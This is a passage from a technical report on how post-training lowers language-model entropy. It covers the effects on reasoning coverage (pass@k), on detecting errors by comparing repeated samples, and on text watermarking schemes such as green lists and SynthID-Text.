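*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared many of these techniques on one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. All runs used the same collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems. (Jin, Gao and colleagues are not the Jin and colleagues who tested temperature scaling.)

| Training | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
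|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | not given | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
| Entropy bonus that adapts to a target | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| No tokens with negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| No tokens with positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

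*Accuracy and pass@64 are averages over five mathematics tests.*

The last two rows separate the effects of rewarding success and punishing failure. Removing negative advantages made entropy collapse further than under GRPO, while removing positive ones kept it high. Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of collapse. The model mostly samples likely tokens, so rewarding a sample usually strengthens an already likely token, while punishing one usually shifts probability to alternatives.

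Both kinds of advantage are still useful, as the models in the last two rows had lower average accuracy than any other trained model in the table. Jin and colleagues therefore give positive-advantage tokens more weight when entropy is above a target of 0.2 and less when it is below. This produced the highest average accuracy of all their runs, 45.7 percent, but that is less than a percentage point above GRPO.

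The experiments also show that a model can gain accuracy without a lasting loss of entropy. The adaptive bonus in the table applies only when entropy falls below its level before training. With this bonus, entropy dropped at first, then recovered and stayed near that level, while accuracy kept rising and ended slightly above GRPO's.

The effect on pass@64 is clearer than the effect on accuracy. Across all the mathematics results, including some not in the table, runs that ended with entropy below 0.02 had a pass@64 between 67.7 and 71.3 percent, while those that ended above 0.1 had between 72.0 and 75.8 percent. Within the higher group, more entropy did not consistently improve pass@64. Avoiding near-total collapse therefore seems to matter more than maximising entropy, at least for mathematics. On tests of programming and instruction following, which the training data didn't cover, the runs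 with the most entropy had some of the lowest pass@64 scores.

Entropy collapse also worsened overconfidence. Before training, the model gave correct answers a higher average log-probability per token than wrong ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap, so probability became less useful for spotting errors. A small entropy penalty strengthened this effect, while progressively larger bonuses weakened it. Because the researchers varied the entropy coefficient directly, this is better evidence than a correlation between separately trained models. However, they compared probability distributions and did not measure calibration error.

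### Whether training makes more problems solvable

The ranking of two models by pass@k can reverse as k grows. Suppose one model has a 5 percent chance of solving each problem in a test on any attempt, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt, they score 5 and 50 percent. The first model moves ahead at 14 attempts, and with 64 it reaches 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96 percent, while the second is still at 50.

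Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The starting models for mathematics were base models, but some of those for programming and images had already been instruction-tuned. The RLVR models did better on the first attempt, but the starting models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RLVR version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

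With enough attempts, a base model can guess some final answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K. The base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it had answered correctly, compared with 23 of 25 for the RLVR model. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

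Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes existing solutions easier to sample but doesn't add new ones. There is good evidence that it makes existing solutions easier to sample. The claim that it adds nothing new is harder to test, because a base model gives every possible text some probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually solve a problem. The set of problems within a model's "boundary" therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed. To check whether the base model could plausibly have produced the RLVR model's reasoning, they measured the probability it assigned to that reasoning. The probability was high, but they tested only two problems.

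Lower entropy explains only part of the pass@k gap between the RLVR model and its base model. When Yue and colleagues raised the RLVR model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but the base model stayed ahead. A higher temperature can't selectively restore a method that training has suppressed. Surprisingly, a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Training on a stronger model's reasoning improved results at every k.

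#### Replies and later tests

Some later results favour RLVR but come from too few attempts per question to settle the matter. *Table-R1* (2025) found that training raised pass@k on questions about tables at every k tested, but the largest k was 32. In the tests by Yue and colleagues, the base model often overtook the trained model only at larger k.

In Jin and colleagues' results at 64 attempts, ordinary GRPO with four updates per batch raised the average score, but the base model still did better on three of the five mathematics tests. Much of the rise came from AIME 2025, where GRPO solved 17 of the 30 problems and the base model solved 10. The Clip-Cov version beat the base model on all five tests, which suggests that the loss of coverage isn't inevitable at that number of attempts. *Arbitrary Entropy Policy Optimization* reports beating the base model even at 1,024 attempts.

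*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems instead of averages. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. The total number of solvable problems can therefore barely change despite both gains and losses. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. A model that solves a problem 0.2 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing it 256 times in a row, so the problem can appear to become solvable without any training.

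In a second experiment from the same work, which doesn't depend on following individual problems, the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Training on problems with higher success rates could lower it, and the drop tended to grow with the success rate. This suggests that much of the narrowing comes from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve. The hardest problems are also those where ordinary GRPO most often learns nothing, because every attempt in the group gets the same reward.

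*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training has two stages, which could reconcile the conflicting findings. The two-option example also has two stages, with entropy rising while a rare correct answer becomes more probable and falling once that answer is the more likely option. Studies might therefore find expansion or shrinkage depending on when in training they stop.

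### Which entropy was lost

Yu and colleagues tested whether total entropy is a good guide to reasoning ability. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same 8,000 problems, using GRPO and five variants.

The variants' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. GTPO reduced entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, but the larger model still solved 71.0 percent of MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 71.8 percent under GRPO. Among the smaller models, Clip-Cov had one of the lowest final entropies and the best average accuracy over five tests. Among the larger ones, KL-Cov had the best average accuracy.

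Clip-Cov also failed badly in one run, where the larger model's accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 60.8 percent at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and it almost stopped giving a final answer in the required format. Because nearly every attempt failed, the attempts within each group received the same reward, which left training almost no signal to correct the problem. In contrast, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical report on training an AI agent, describes a Clip-Cov run in which entropy declined gently from about 0.73 to 0.64. The method can evidently work well, but holding entropy steady does not guarantee that a run will succeed.

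Huang and colleagues' identity for response entropy implies that total entropy can fall just because a model makes fewer mistakes. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in token entropy, which was higher in failed answers than in successful ones in every comparison. This remained true for right and wrong answers to the same question, although the difference was statistically clear in only 10 of 12 cases.

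Successful answers can also differ in wording but use the same method, such as algebra or geometry. Yu and colleagues therefore group valid solutions by method and calculate the effective number of methods as the exponential of the entropy over the groups. If a model uses four methods equally often, the number is 4. If, after training, it uses one method for 85 percent of its solutions and each of the others for 5 percent, the number falls to 1.8, which is 45 percent of its original value.

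The actual losses were much smaller: the trained models retained between 84 and almost 100 percent of their base model's variety of methods. Models that retained more variety also tended to have a higher pass@64 on MATH500. Among the five larger models with usable results, ranking by variety retained and ranking by pass@64 gave the same order. First-attempt accuracy didn't follow that order. DAPO, a GRPO variant that includes clip-higher, retained slightly less variety than GRPO in the larger model but solved 77.2 percent of MATH500 on the first attempt.

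The link to pass@64 is only suggestive, because the experiments covered few models, all from one family, and ran each method once. They offer limited support for Yue and colleagues. None of the larger trained models beat the base model's pass@64 of 94.8 percent, while four of the six smaller ones beat their own base model's score by less than a percentage point.

A developer who wants to know whether training is narrowing a model harmfully should measure entropy separately for right and wrong answers, how many different methods the valid solutions use, and pass@k at a large k. The share of unanimous groups and the length of answers can give early warning of a failure like Clip-Cov's. These checks take more work than logging token entropy, which the software can calculate from probabilities it already has. Counting methods is the hardest, because it requires several correct solutions to each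 problem and a judge that can tell a different method from the same method reworded.

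## Detecting errors by comparing repeated samples

Differences among a model's answers to the same question can also reveal mistakes. If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital in six attempts out of ten and Sydney in the other four, some of the attempts must be wrong, and a program can detect this without knowing the right answer. If post-training makes all ten attempts agree, the program can no longer detect errors this way, even if every attempt names Sydney.

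### From repeated answers to a score

Semantic entropy measures this disagreement as the entropy over groups of answers that share a meaning. Kuhn and colleagues form the groups with a small classifier that checks whether two sampled answers imply each other. On 300 hand-labelled examples, the classifier correctly judged whether answers shared a meaning 93 percent of the time for one set of questions and 96 percent for another. The experiments sampled answers from base models.

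Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version for services that don't reveal probabilities. It uses each group's share of the samples in place of its probability. If ten answers split six to four between two groups, the entropy is 0.67 nats. If all ten fall in one group, it is zero.

The method is meant to detect arbitrary errors, meaning those that change with the random seed. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name the right variant in one attempt and a similar but incorrect one in the next. Farquhar and colleagues say the method doesn't help with consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data.

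Researchers usually evaluate these scores by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.67 and 0, and two right answers both score 0. Of the four pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong answer scores higher in two and ties in two, so the AUROC is (2 + 2 × 0.5)/4 = 0.75.

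### When every sample agrees

If all ten samples fall into one group, the score is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Among such questions, all scores are tied, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Drawing more samples helps only if the model still has a reasonable chance of giving another answer. An alternative with a probability of 1 percent has about a 10 percent chance of appearing at least once in ten samples, and about a 63 percent chance in a hundred.

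In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often this happens on the 790 questions of TruthfulQA. With ten samples per question at temperature 1, an instruction-tuned model's answers formed a single group on 40 percent of the questions. On those questions, semantic entropy necessarily scored 0.500, while the average token entropy of a single answer scored 0.603. In a smaller test at temperature 1.5, the answers still formed a single group on 38 percent of questions.

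Even on the other 60 percent of questions, where the answers did vary, semantic entropy reached only 0.572 and token entropy 0.587. TruthfulQA is close to a worst case for the method, because its questions target the consistent misconceptions that Farquhar and colleagues exclude.

Huang and colleagues, who found that post-training multiplies confident errors, also tested whether those errors persist when the model is resampled. They drew ten new answers for each error at temperature 0.7, and 68.4 percent of the errors kept recurring as the same false answer. At temperature 1, the figure was 44 percent for Mistral 7B and 50 percent for Qwen3 8B, but the right answer rarely replaced the false one.

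This test covers only errors with a probability of at least 0.95, so the repeat rate is almost bound to be high. A one-token answer with a probability of exactly 0.95 has a 60 percent chance of appearing in all ten samples at temperature 1, and about an 86 percent chance at temperature 0.7 if a single alternative has all the remaining probability. A base model's confident errors should repeat about as often, but post-training changes how many of these errors there are.

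Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy detected errors less well in instruction-tuned models (AUROC 0.51) than in base models (0.78). The 0.51 may mainly reflect confident answers, since it is close to the AUROC of 0.52 to 0.54 for agreement between samples in a separate test limited to answers with confidence above 0.95.

### Large differences between models

Liu compared base and post-trained models on the first 200 TruthfulQA questions, again with ten samples each.

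| Model | Questions with a single group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 1.0% | 9.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, instruction-tuned | 28.5% | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 5.5% | 7.3 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 1.0% | 7.9 |
| Zephyr 7B: base | 0.0% | 9.3 |
| Zephyr 7B: after SFT | 1.5% | 8.6 |
| Zephyr 7B: after DPO | 4.0% | 8.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B: base | 0.0% | 9.5 |
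| Tülu 3 8B: after SFT | 0.0% | 9.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B: after DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.3 |

The contrast between the two Qwen3 models is strong evidence that post-training can cause the collapse, but the Tülu 3 results show that it doesn't always. Liu therefore advises developers to measure the share of single-group questions on their own model before relying on repeated samples to detect errors.

Liu attributes the collapse to DPO rather than SFT, but the Zephyr figures only partly support this. DPO added more single-group questions than SFT did, but the average number of groups fell by about the same amount at each stage. In Tülu 3, the average rose after DPO and RLVR. Qwen3 shows by far the largest effect, but it has no public SFT checkpoint, so nobody can trace its collapse to a particular stage.

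Tülu 3's near-immunity should also be treated with caution, because Huang and colleagues found that its confident errors increased at every stage. The answers in Huang's study were about three tokens long, while Liu allowed up to 40. Longer answers can repeat the same false claim with different wording and details, and Liu's main method of grouping answers is sensitive to wording.

### What counts as the same answer

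That method doesn't test meaning directly. It joins two answers when the pairs of adjacent characters in them overlap by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu also tried other thresholds and methods:

| Grouping method | Questions tested | Questions with a single group |
|---|---|---|
| Character overlap, threshold 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.5 | 790 | 28% / 40% / 55% |
| Embedding similarity, threshold 0.80 / 0.85 / 0.90 | 790 | 60% / 79% / 92% |
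| Mutual implication, three classifiers | 200 | 6% to 9% |

The first two rows show the opposite of the expected trend, since a higher similarity threshold should split groups and make single groups rarer. Another of Liu's tests, on Mistral 7B, did show that trend, with the share of single groups falling from 94 to 78 to 14 percent as the embedding threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.90. The thresholds in the 790-question test may be mislabelled. Even if they are, a small change in threshold moves the headline figure by 12 to 19 points.

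The choice of method matters even more. Mistral 7B's sampled answers all fall into a single group on 1 percent of questions when grouped by character overlap, and on 78 percent of a smaller set when grouped by embeddings, so even the ranking of model families could depend on the method. With a second embedding model, the figure for the smaller set was 92 percent. The two embedding models' counts of groups per question were almost uncorrelated (0.03), though Liu treats the second result as independent confirmation. Collapse is common by both measures, but they differ on which questions it affects, so they are little help in deciding which answer to check.

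Mutual implication, the original test, errs in the other direction. It separates answers that make the same point with different details, because they don't imply each other. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the method raised a false alarm because some answers gave a full date and others only the year. In Liu's test, semantic entropy with this grouping had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.51. At least 91 percent of the questions had more than one group, so ties can't explain that result. Either the groups reflected differences of detail, or the model's errors were no more variable than its correct answers.

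Loose grouping can also hide real disagreement. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank BNY, tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven sets of questions and grouped answers by embedding similarity. Depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers fell into a single group for 39 to 99 percent of the questions that produced false answers. At 99 percent, the AUROC of a score based on these groups can't exceed 0.505, however well the score works on the remaining questions.

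The 99 percent came from financial summaries, where changing one name or figure barely alters a paragraph's embedding. Replacing the groups with a score based on how similar the answers were raised GPT-5.4's AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75 on these summaries, and from 0.50 to 0.77 on amounts read from handwritten cheques. The grouping had discarded differences between the samples. The same change didn't help GPT-4.1-mini on the summaries, where its AUROC was 0.47.

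### Where repeated samples still help

Farquhar and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that semantic entropy can detect errors after post-training. They tested chat and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral on five sets of questions. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. The result was stable across model families and sizes.

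This conflicts with the 0.51 from Huang and colleagues, since both teams tested a Mistral 7B model on TriviaQA. Their settings differed in ways that could matter, as Farquhar and colleagues asked for whole sentences, while Huang and colleagues asked for just a name and sampled at a low temperature, which suppresses alternatives. Semantic entropy also did better in another of Liu's settings, reaching 0.64 on TruthfulQA with answers of up to 200 tokens from Mistral 7B.

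Results on newer models are mostly weaker. In *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 error detectors, semantic entropy scored between 0.59 and 0.66 on question answering with four post-trained Llama and Qwen3 models. Pawar and colleagues found 0.48 to 0.62 with GPT-5.4. The tasks also changed, so newer post-training may not explain the weaker results. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that normally accompany some of their questions, so the models had to answer from memory, which makes arbitrary guesses more likely. None of the three studies includes base models, so they can't show how much of the weakness comes from post-training.

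The headline figures may also overstate how often a model repeats the same false answer in every sample. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when Llama 3 8B Instruct answered falsely on SQuAD, a set of reading questions, all ten of its samples were identical in about 12 percent of cases. Comparing samples would miss those errors, but most of the errors showed at least some variation.

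### Signals that do not need varied answers

A model's token probabilities can show uncertainty that a few samples don't. If a model gives its answer to one question a probability of 0.99 and its answer to another 0.90, ten samples will all agree about 90 percent of the time for the first question and 35 percent for the second. When all ten agree on both questions, semantic entropy is zero for both, but the probabilities still differ. Liu found that Zephyr kept 66 percent of its base model's token entropy after DPO, so this signal was weaker but still present.

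Li and colleagues compared several signals on the same answers:

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Agreement of five samples with the main answer | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Average token log-probability of one answer | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
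| Classifier trained on internal activations | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

*AUROC, averaged over sets of questions.*

Token probabilities detected errors better than semantic entropy on all four models, with a fraction of the computation. The second row shows that repeated samples can still be useful, at least with the Llama models, if the software checks whether they support the main answer instead of sorting them into groups.

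How well token probabilities detect errors depends heavily on the task. On TruthfulQA, Liu's AUROC for token entropy was 0.62 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama and 0.49 with Qwen3 14B. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems it reached 0.72, but answer length alone reached 0.85, and adding entropy to length barely improved the result. Asking the model whether its answer is true is also unreliable. On TruthfulQA this scored 0.43, worse than chance, because the model labeled 90 percent of its answers true when 42 percent were.

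Classifiers trained on activations have the highest scores in the table for three of the four models, and the earlier work on confident errors found that activations still separate right answers from wrong ones after DPO. But these classifiers need labelled examples and access to the model's internals. Li and colleagues trained and tested them on the same kinds of questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that a similar classifier did worse when the training and test questions came from different datasets, and that semantic entropy beat it even when they came from the same one.

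Confident errors remain hard for every method to detect. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.95, Huang and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 for the entropy of the model's output probabilities, well above the AUROC for agreement between samples. Entropy's better average ranking didn't help when they required each method to keep at least 97 percent of correct answers, a strict setting that a working system might need. An entropy threshold then caught only 4.8 percent of Llama 3 8B's confident errors, and voting over ten samples caught 6.8 percent.

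Combining signals helps somewhat. A classifier that Pawar and colleagues trained on both token probabilities and differences in meaning came first or tied for first in 11 of 26 comparisons. The classifier also needs labelled examples. Some errors escape both signals. Among false answers whose samples formed a single group, between 21 and 56 percent, depending on the dataset, had lower token uncertainty than a typical correct answer. Token entropy also couldn't be calculated for GPT-5.4, because its interface returned the probability of only one candidate per token.

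A second model can expose an error that the first repeats. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) compute a score by measuring how much a model's answers differ from those of other models, then subtracting how much that model's own answers differ from each other. If one model always answers "Sydney" and the others always answer "Canberra", the first difference is large and the second is zero, so the score is high. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Among the 5 percent of answers with the least variation between samples, wrong answers had significantly higher scores than right ones.

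Comparing answers across models needn't take more samples, since two answers from each of five models replaced ten from one. It worked best on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions and translation. But models from different companies often give similar answers, so if they have all learned the same misconception, they will agree on it and the score will stay low.

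## Watermarking text from low-entropy models

Watermarking, like comparing repeated samples, works only when a model has more than one plausible next token. A watermark uses a secret key to steer the choice among these tokens, and anyone with the key can later test a text for the resulting pattern.

### Green and red tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) proposed the design on which many later ones build. Before each token, the software combines the previous token with the key to seed a random number generator, which colours half of the vocabulary green and the rest red. It then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, applies softmax and samples as usual. Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of any green token against any red one by exp(2), or about 7.4.

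The detector repeats the colouring for each token in a text and counts the green ones. It needs the key, but not the model or the prompt. Text written without the key should be about half green. If G of T tokens are green, the score is

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds T/2. With a threshold of 4, about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts trigger a false alarm.

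A stricter version bans red tokens altogether and needs only 16 tokens to reach a z-score of 4, but half of the time it would prevent the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". Adding δ instead lets the model write a near-certain token whatever its colour. This protects the quality of predictable text but leaves almost no watermark signal in it.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the softer version on OPT-1.3B, a base model, which continued news articles for 200 tokens. On average, 159.5 of the tokens were green. The detector identified 98.4 percent of the texts, including every text outside the lowest quarter by entropy. The texts it missed were typically passages the model had memorised from human writing. This is a favourable case, because a base model writing news has far more freedom in its choice of tokens than an assistant answering a question.

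### How much text a detector needs

Suppose only two tokens are plausible and each gets its colour independently. Both are green a quarter of the time, both are red a quarter of the time, and the colours differ the other half of the time, when δ has an effect. If the two tokens are equally likely before δ is added, the green one is sampled in 88 percent of the cases where the colours differ, so the overall green share is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.88, or 69 percent. At that rate the average z-score reaches 4 after about 110 tokens.

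If the two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the model nearly always picks the likelier one. Even when the likelier token is red and the other is green, δ raises the green token's probability only from 1 to 7 percent. Overall, 51.7 percent of tokens are green, so the detector needs about 13,800 tokens to identify the watermark.

| Token probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Green share | Tokens for an average z-score of 4 |
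|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 69.0% | 110 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | 60.9% | 340 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.06 | 51.7% | 13,800 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28 | 79.5% | 46 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 54.8% | 1,700 |

*Calculated for δ = 2, assuming that every token in the text has the same distribution.*

The required length grows with the inverse square of the excess over 50 percent. Between the first and third rows, entropy falls about twelvefold and the required length rises 125-fold. The last two rows use the four-token example from the start of the report, where concentration reduced the branching factor from 3.6 to 1.18. After that reduction, a detector needs several pages of text to find the watermark, rather than a short paragraph.

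Kirchenbauer and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the expected green share using a measure they call spike entropy, Σ p/(1 + cp), which is small when a few tokens hold most of the probability. At δ = 2 with half the vocabulary green, c is 0.76 and the bound is 0.88 times the average spike entropy. For the two-token cases above, the bound is 64 percent at even odds but only 50.6 percent at probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01.

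A larger δ strengthens the signal but damages the text. At δ = 5, a token with a probability of 1 percent would be sampled 60 percent of the time when it was green and the near-certain token was red. In code or arithmetic, sampling the unlikely token would often produce an error.

### Preserving the distribution on average

Other watermarks leave the model's probabilities unchanged and replace only the random numbers used for sampling. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2025) describes one such design by Scott Aaronson. The key and the preceding tokens determine a number u between 0 and 1 for each candidate token, and the software picks the candidate with the highest u^(1/p), where p is the candidate's probability. Over many keys, each token is chosen exactly as often as it would be in ordinary sampling.

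The detector checks whether the chosen tokens have unusually high numbers. When a token with probability p is chosen, its number averages 1/(1 + p). This average is 0.67 when p is 0.5 but only 0.503 when p is 0.99, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text, so this design also depends on entropy.

Google uses a different sampling watermark, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini assistant. SynthID-Text chooses each token through a tournament, as described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024). With three rounds, the software draws eight candidates from the model's distribution, allowing repeats, and pairs them off. The key assigns every token a 0 or a 1 in each round. A 1 beats a 0, and the software breaks ties at random. The final winner becomes the next token. To check a text, the detector averages the 0s and 1s of its tokens.

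When two tokens are equally likely, the eight draws almost always include both. If their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 instead, all eight draws are the same token 92 percent of the time, and the tournament then has no effect on which token is chosen. Dathathri and colleagues list RLHF among the things that can lower entropy in this way.

In a single round, if both candidates in a pair are the same token, the winner has a 1 half of the time. If they are different tokens, the winner has a 1 unless both have a 0, which raises the share to 75 percent. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *More Haste, Less Speed* that the overall share of 1s is therefore 3/4 − (1/4)Σp², where p is each token's probability. For two tokens, this is 62.5 percent at even odds and 50.5 percent when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01.

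One round gives a weak signal, so SynthID-Text typically uses 30, but they all draw on the same entropy. If two equally likely tokens have different values in the first round, their probabilities become 75 and 25 percent, which leaves less entropy for the second round. Chen's team therefore weakened every round by a fifth. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, this raised the detection rate for 150-token texts from 75.1 to 79.7 percent.

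A watermark can preserve the model's output distribution when averaged over keys and still reduce variety under any one key. In Aaronson's design, the same prompt and key always produce the same response. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge some loss of variety between responses in the version of SynthID-Text that they tested, although feedback on nearly 20 million Gemini responses showed no loss of quality. A watermark can therefore narrow a model's output somewhat further than post-training already has.

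### Detection on post-trained models

Few studies seem to have tested the same watermark on a base model and its post-trained version, so researchers have to infer the effect of post-training from comparisons between prompts or between different models.

Bahri and Wieting watermarked responses from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, and estimated the entropy of each prompt's responses from four unwatermarked samples. Detection accuracy was about ten points lower on the 20% of prompts with the lowest entropy than on the 20% with the highest.

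The gap may well be larger in ordinary use, because the test left out short factual replies, which are the hardest to watermark. The researchers kept only prompts with human answers of at least 50 tokens and stopped the models from ending a response before 250 tokens.

In another experiment, a logistic regression combined the watermark's score with that of an ordinary classifier, a small language model (RoBERTa) fine-tuned to recognise the watermarked model's writing.

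| Watermark | Watermark alone | Classifier alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's design | 90.4% | 86.0% | 98.3% |
| Green list, δ = 0.5 | 58.0% | 85.9% | 96.2% |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 80.6% | 85.1% | 96.7% |
| Green list, δ = 3 | 90.2% | 82.2% | 98.2% |

*Accuracy at telling 100 tokens of Gemma's text from human answers to the same prompts. Guessing would score 50 percent.*

On the lowest-entropy fifth of prompts, the combination raised accuracy from 75 to over 95 percent, because the classifier's accuracy hardly varied with entropy. But a classifier needs examples of the model's writing, and its false-alarm rate is estimated from tests on particular datasets, whereas a watermark's follows from its design. Paraphrasing the text with another model removed most of the watermark. Adding other detectors then usually helped little, although adding RoBERTa still gave Aaronson's design a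 gain of 8 percent.

The green-list watermark with δ = 2 did much worse here than on OPT-1.3B. Some of the difference must come from the shorter texts and other settings, so it can't be used to measure the effect of post-training.

In *WaterMax*, Giboulot and Furon (2024) compared watermarking on three post-trained models. They generated 296 news articles, book reports and stories with each model and allowed one false alarm in a million. Both the green list and Aaronson's design almost always failed on Llama-2-7b-chat, even with a large δ. Both worked well on Phi-3-mini, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell in between. Entropy was also lowest in Llama-2-7b-chat, where many tokens were close to certain, and highest in Phi-3-mini. Yang and colleagues found that post-training had sharply reduced Llama 2's branching factor, so post-training probably accounts for part of the failure. But the three models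 also differ in size and training data.

### Ignoring predictable tokens

Predictable tokens don't help the detector, and they dilute the signal from the other tokens. *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (2024) explains that this is why detectors easily mistake low-entropy watermarked text for human writing.

Suppose a tenth of the tokens in a text are even choices between two options, and the rest are choices between options with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. At δ = 2, a detector that counts every token needs a text of about 3,400 tokens to reach an average z-score of 4. A detector that counts only the uncertain tenth needs a text of about 1,100 tokens. Weighting each token by its expected signal lowers this to about 1,030.

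SWEET, introduced in *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023), marks and counts only tokens above an entropy threshold. EWD, introduced in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, gives high-entropy tokens more weight during detection. Both need the model at detection time to calculate entropy, which takes a lot of compute and means an outside detector would need a copy of the model. *Invisible Entropy* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the model in this step with a 130-million-parameter predictor that estimates whether the next token's entropy is high or low. The paper compares the methods on two sets of programming problems, using the 15.5-billion-parameter code model StarCoder.

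| Method | HumanEval solved | HumanEval detected | MBPP solved | MBPP detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 33.4% | – | 37.8% | – |
| Green list | 25.3% | 65.2% | 24.2% | 71.8% |
| EWD | 29.5% | 78.0% | 29.3% | 67.8% |
| SWEET | 30.1% | 78.9% | 32.2% | 53.6% |
| Invisible Entropy | 29.4% | 78.7% | 30.1% | 53.4% |

*Detection rates are for a false-alarm rate below 5 percent.*

The small predictor almost matched SWEET with the full model, though it is under 1 percent of the full model's size. On HumanEval, all three entropy-based methods produced better code and had higher detection rates than the plain green list. On MBPP, they produced better code, but the green list had a higher detection rate. Every watermark in the table reduced the number of problems the model solved.

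Outside programming, ignoring low-entropy tokens may bring little benefit. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, tested this on watermarked versions of passages from Dickens. For many settings, no entropy threshold improved detection by more than 5 percent on at least half of the passages. Where one did, the typical gain never exceeded 20 percent. One possible reason is that the detector measured entropy without seeing the original passage. A word that was almost certain when the model could see Dickens's sentence can look uncertain without it.

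*Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (Cai, Ding and Tao, 2025) instead delays the watermark. Each sampled token adds one minus its probability to a running total, and marking begins only when the total passes a threshold. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.5, while one at 0.99 adds only 0.01. This keeps the watermark from corrupting a short fixed answer, such as a line of Shakespeare, but leaves such answers untraceable. The paper tests the method only on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

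### Choosing between drafts and sentences

Two sentences can differ substantially even if most of their tokens were predictable once each sentence had begun. A watermarking method that compares whole passages can use these differences, whereas one that works token by token generates only one passage.

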